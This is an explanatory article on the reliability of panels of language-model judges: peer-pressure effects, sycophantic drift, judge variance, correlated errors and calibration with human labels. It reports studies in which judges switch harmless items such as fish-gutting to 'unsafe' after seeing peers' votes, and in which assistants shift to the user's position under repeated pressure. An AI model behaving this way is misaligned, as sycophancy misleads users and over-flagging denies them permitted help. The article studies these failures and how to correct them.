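One of the harmless items asked for the best way to gut a fish. All six models called it safe on their own, and all six called it unsafe after the peers did. Most models gave in to pressure toward "unsafe" but resisted pressure toward "safe", so voting made the false alarms worse and limited the missed items. On three of the datasets, models that disagreed with the peers switched to "unsafe" 75.3% of the time and to "safe" 16.8% of the time.

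Hu and Qu used each model's own false-alarm rate to predict the panel's, assuming the models voted independently. They predicted 43.9% with abstaining peers and 100% with wrong ones, almost exactly what they observed. The misleading message therefore raised the panel's rate by raising the rates of individual models. The panel included models from five families, so using different models offers little protection when they all read the same message.

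These effects may differ in size for other judges. The six models are fairly old and mostly small, and commercial models varied widely in a smaller test. Even the abstaining peers raised the models' average false alarm rate from 36.4% to 56.5%.

### Three ways to collect five votes

Suppose a developer wants five votes on the bridge item after a user has objected to the "Yes". The table compares three designs, assuming that the judge returns "No" 10% of the time without the objection and 70% of the time with it.

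| Design | What the judge sees | Chance that the majority is "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Five new conversations without the objection | The original prompt | 0.9% |
| Five new conversations with the objection | The prompt, the first "Yes" and the objection | 83.7% |
| One conversation, with the question asked five times after the objection | All of this, plus the judge's earlier answers | 70%, if it always repeats its first answer |

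New conversations without the objection measure the judge's own verdict. Including the objection in each one measures how the judge responds to it, which is useful for testing the judge but not for deciding the item.

Five answers from one conversation are not independent votes. Suppose a judge shown an objection answers "No" 70% of the time. If it always repeats its first answer within a conversation, all five answers will be "No" 70% of the time. Five separate calls that each include the objection would all return "No" only 17% of the time.

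The answers may also drift if the user keeps arguing. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás et al., 2026), a simulated user pressed assistants on contested topics for five turns. The assistant kept the same position throughout in only 31.5% of 289 conversations. In 44.0% of the conversations where the user took a side, the assistant started with a different position and ended on the user's side. These assistants were giving opinions rather than grading text, but a judge's later answers would depend on the earlier conversation in the same way.

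A model can sometimes get a verdict free of user pressure on its own. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test with 60 disputes between a user and another person. Models could send the question to a fresh copy of themselves without revealing which side the user was on. With this option, their decisions matched those of models that were never told the user's side.

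If the objection contains real evidence, the new prompt should include it and show both cases side by side.

### When the judge itself is strict or lenient

Even without an objection, all calls to one model share that model's tendencies. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these tendencies affect benchmark scores. The study used five models both to produce answers and to judge them, on the 80 questions of MT-Bench and the 50 simulated therapy sessions of MindEval.

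They treat each score as a sum:

score = panel average + item effect + answer effect + judge offset + residual

The panel average is the mean score the five judges would give a model. The item effect reflects how well the model handles a particular question, and the answer effect reflects variation between its answers to the same question. The judge offset is how far one judge's scores for that model typically lie above or below the panel average. The residual is the part of a score that the other terms don't explain.

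With n items, m answers per item and K judges from a pool of K_pool, the variance of the benchmark score is

V_item / n + V_answer / (nm) + V_residual / (nmK) + (V_judge / K) × (K_pool − K) / (K_pool − 1)

The judge term contains neither n nor m, so adding questions or answers doesn't reduce it. It reaches zero only when the whole pool judges every answer.

On MT-Bench, the scores for Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers had a residual variance of 0.830 and a judge variance of 0.427, so the residual matters more for a single score. Averaging one judge's scores over 80 questions reduces the residual variance to about 0.010 but leaves the judge variance at 0.427, which is 41 times as large.

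Zhu and colleagues describe this gap as roughly two orders of magnitude on both benchmarks. Their variances give ratios of 36 to 53 on MT-Bench and about 30 to 200 on MindEval, so "two orders" somewhat overstates the gap on MT-Bench. Measured by standard deviation, the judge's offset is about 6 to 14 times as large as the residual error.

These results are compatible with the large variation that Ayyagari and Yagubyan found on individual items, because random changes largely cancel out in a benchmark average, while a judge's strictness doesn't. For single scores, the residual was larger than the judge variance for all five models on MT-Bench, but only for GPT-5.2 on MindEval.

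Each judge scored each answer only once, so the residual combines variation between calls with effects such as a judge being strict about creative writing but lenient about mathematics. Repeating the call wouldn't remove those effects. Variation between identical calls must therefore be smaller than the residual, which makes the judge's offset even larger by comparison.

### Rotating the judges

Judges are harder on some models than on others, which can change a ranking, whereas lowering every model's score equally wouldn't. On MT-Bench, three different models came first depending on the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B tied for first when it judged itself, although the panel ranked it last.

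CyclicJudge reduces this problem without extra calls. It shuffles the items and assigns the judges in turn, so each of five judges scores 16 of the 80 questions. Strict and lenient judges therefore count equally in the average. With five calls per question, the wrong model came first in 51.3% of simulated benchmarks that used a single judge throughout. The rate was 32.8% with a random judge for each answer, 27.2% when all five judges scored the same answer, and 20.0% with rotation. With 50 calls per question, the rate fell to 0.2% with rotation but was still about half with a single judge.

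"Wrong" here means different from the full panel's ranking. If all five judges prefer long answers, rotation keeps that preference. Rotation also doesn't improve individual verdicts, because with one call per item, some items get a strict judge and others a lenient one. That is acceptable in a leaderboard but not in a safety filter.

### Rewording the prompt

Nogueira and colleagues also tested whether the verdicts of their judge, Qwen3.5-397B, depended on the prompt. The judge classified 299 conversations under each of two prompts, according to whether the assistant had agreed with a claim, disagreed, stayed neutral or refused to engage. The original prompt required a verdict between tags, while the new one required structured output with the evidence and reasoning before the verdict. The verdicts matched in 275 conversations (92.0%).

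Some of the remaining 8% may be due to chance, because Nogueira and colleagues did not repeat the original prompt as a control. They also changed the format and the order of the reasoning as well as the wording. The result is still useful to compare with the effect of changing the model. Agreement between pairs of four judge models ranged from 77.7% to 90.0%.

Rerunning the whole conversation affected the judge's verdicts more than changing the prompt did. When the same simulated user talked to the same assistant twice, the verdicts on the two conversations agreed only 79.1% of the time. Judging one transcript repeatedly would not reduce that variation.

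### How much different models share their errors

Different models often make the same mistakes, so a panel of them is a weaker remedy for one model's habits than it seems. Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to about two independent votes. Two other groups have since made similar measurements. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compares small open judges with some of the strongest commercial ones, and *SynthAVE* (2026) reports results for a panel that checks e-commerce labels.

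| Source | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models with 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The strongest judges shared the most errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs of answers, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Hossain and colleagues did not establish why. Wrong reference labels could explain part of this, because good judges will all appear to err on a mislabeled item. Changing up to 10% of the labels at random barely affected the correlation among the open judges. Mislabeling could matter more for judges that are right over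 90% of the time, since it would account for a larger share of their few apparent errors.

Agreement among judges is therefore weaker evidence of correctness than it looks. All nine of Kohli's judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. If judges with the same accuracy had erred independently, about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong. Some of the errors may be defensible readings, since the reference was the majority vote of 100 human annotators and many items were ambiguous. But the judges' errors remained highly correlated on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed.

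Adjusting the temperature or rewording the prompt hardly changed Kohli's result. The effective number of votes was 2.18 at temperature zero, 2.17 at 0.5 and 2.17 with a reworded prompt. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94. More elaborate ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve.

Evidence is mixed on whether to choose judges from different companies. In Kohli's data, errors correlated at about 0.44 within a model family and 0.39 across families, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *SynthAVE* found a wider gap, with correlations of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families, and concludes that a new prompt adds less than a new family. Its within-family pairs may include the same model under different prompts, which would explain their stronger correlation.

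A panel can still outperform every one of its judges, as *SynthAVE* reports for its own panel. Kohli's panel scored 72.0% on one dataset, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, but scored 6.5 and 2.5 points below the best judge on two others. Finding the best judge requires labels, so a user without them might reasonably choose a panel to avoid relying on a bad judge.

More independent votes don't guarantee a more accurate panel. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open judges to six commercial ones, the effective number of votes doubled from 1.9 to 3.8 and majority accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three judges from GPT, Claude and Grok scored 93.3% on their own. The mixed panel was the most accurate on a set of safety comparisons, at 71.3%.

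The votes alone can't show whether judges agree because an answer is good or because they share a bias toward its style. *VoirDire* (2026) addresses this by changing a superficial feature, such as an answer's length or formatting, and measuring how the judges' scores change. It then gives less weight to the parts of the scores that such changes affect. This method reduced the average error on numerical scores by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining judges, but it requires someone to suspect the right feature beforehand.

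### Correcting a panel with human labels

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) studied a shared error that voting couldn't remove in *Beyond Consensus*. They had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had all 14 judge whether each comment was valid. Human experts labeled the comments from six of the models and found about 7.5% invalid.

Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Jain and colleagues call this agreeableness bias. It differs from sycophantic drift because nobody pressed the judges to accept anything.

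The aim was to estimate what share of each model's comments was valid. The table shows the errors in those estimates, in percentage points.

| Method | Reported maximum error |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority of 14 judges | 14.8 |
| Majority after repairing unreadable replies | 4.8 |
| Reject a comment if at least 4 judges call it invalid, after the same repairs | 2.8 |
| Regression using labels for five models | 1.2 |

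Missing replies caused most of the majority vote's error. The rule rejected a comment unless at least eight judges accepted it, so each of the 9.7% of judgments without a usable label counted as a vote against it. Rejecting a comment only when at least four judges voted against it avoided this problem.

The veto gave good estimates even though it caught only 30.9% of invalid comments, compared with 19.2% for the majority. It also rejected 4.5% of valid ones. In 100 typical comments, it would miss about five invalid ones and wrongly reject about four valid ones, so its count of invalid comments would be nearly right. A developer comparing models could use that estimate, but a student reading the accepted comments would still see most of the invalid ones.

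The regression uses human labels to estimate how often each judge accepts valid and invalid comments. If g is the share of comments that are valid, a judge should accept

g × (share of valid comments accepted) + (1 − g) × (share of invalid comments accepted)

Suppose a judge accepts 97% of valid comments and 78% of invalid ones. If it accepts 95% of a new model's comments, and g is the share that are valid, then 0.95 = 0.97g + 0.78(1 − g), which gives g ≈ 0.89. The 95% acceptance rate therefore overstates the valid share by about five points. The correction is sensitive to small changes in the acceptance rate. If the judge had accepted 96%, the estimate would have risen to about 0.95. Combining 14 judges makes the result less dependent on any one of them.

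Without any labels, the regression's error was 15.8 points, higher than the majority vote's. With labels for one model, the regression matched the best voting rule, and with labels for two or more it did better. AICET's *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, the group's project page, puts the labeling time at about 200 person-hours for five models' comments.

The comparison between 1.2 and 2.8 points appears to favor the regression unfairly, because 1.2 is its average over six tests, while 2.8 is the veto's worst result among the six models. Each test of the regression used five labeled models for calibration and the remaining one for testing. The regression also assumes that a judge is equally good at spotting every model's mistakes. If a newer model made subtler mistakes, the old labels would overstate how many the judge could catch.

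### Matching the remedy to the error

A remedy that combines several calls can reduce only the errors that differ between those calls. The table lists the main errors, the cost of each remedy, and what each remedy leaves uncorrected.

| Error | Remedy | Cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation between identical calls | Fresh repeats | One call per vote | Everything the calls share |
| Pressure from a speaker | New conversations without the challenge | No more than other fresh repeats | The judge's own errors |
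| Preference for the first or second answer | Both orders | Two calls | Preferences for length or style |
| Dependence on wording | Several equivalent prompts | One call per prompt, plus checking that they mean the same | Errors that appear under every wording |
| One model's strictness or blind spots | Several model families | One call per model, or no extra calls with rotation | Errors the models share |
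| Errors common to the whole panel | Calibration with human labels | People's time | Mistakes in the labels and wrong verdicts on individual items |

Repeating judgments improved accuracy only slightly in Haldar and Hockenmaier's test. Swapping the order of the answers can matter much more, as it did for Feng and colleagues' Qwen judge at temperature zero. *LLM-FACETS* (2026), a paper on an evaluation tool, cites a study in which a panel of smaller models outperformed one large judge for as little as one-seventh of the cost.

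Repeating every combination of remedies five times would be wasteful. With two orders, two wordings and three models, it would take 60 calls per item, while one call per combination takes 12. Those 12 calls also average out random variation, since each is a separate draw.

Human labels are the only remedy in the table for an error that every judge makes, so it matters which items people label. A random sample of 100 comments like those in the Singapore study would include only seven or eight invalid ones, too few to measure how often a judge catches them. Labeling the comments that at least one judge rejected would find invalid ones faster. But about a quarter of the invalid comments were missed by all 14 judges, so people also have to label a random sample of the items that no judge rejected.
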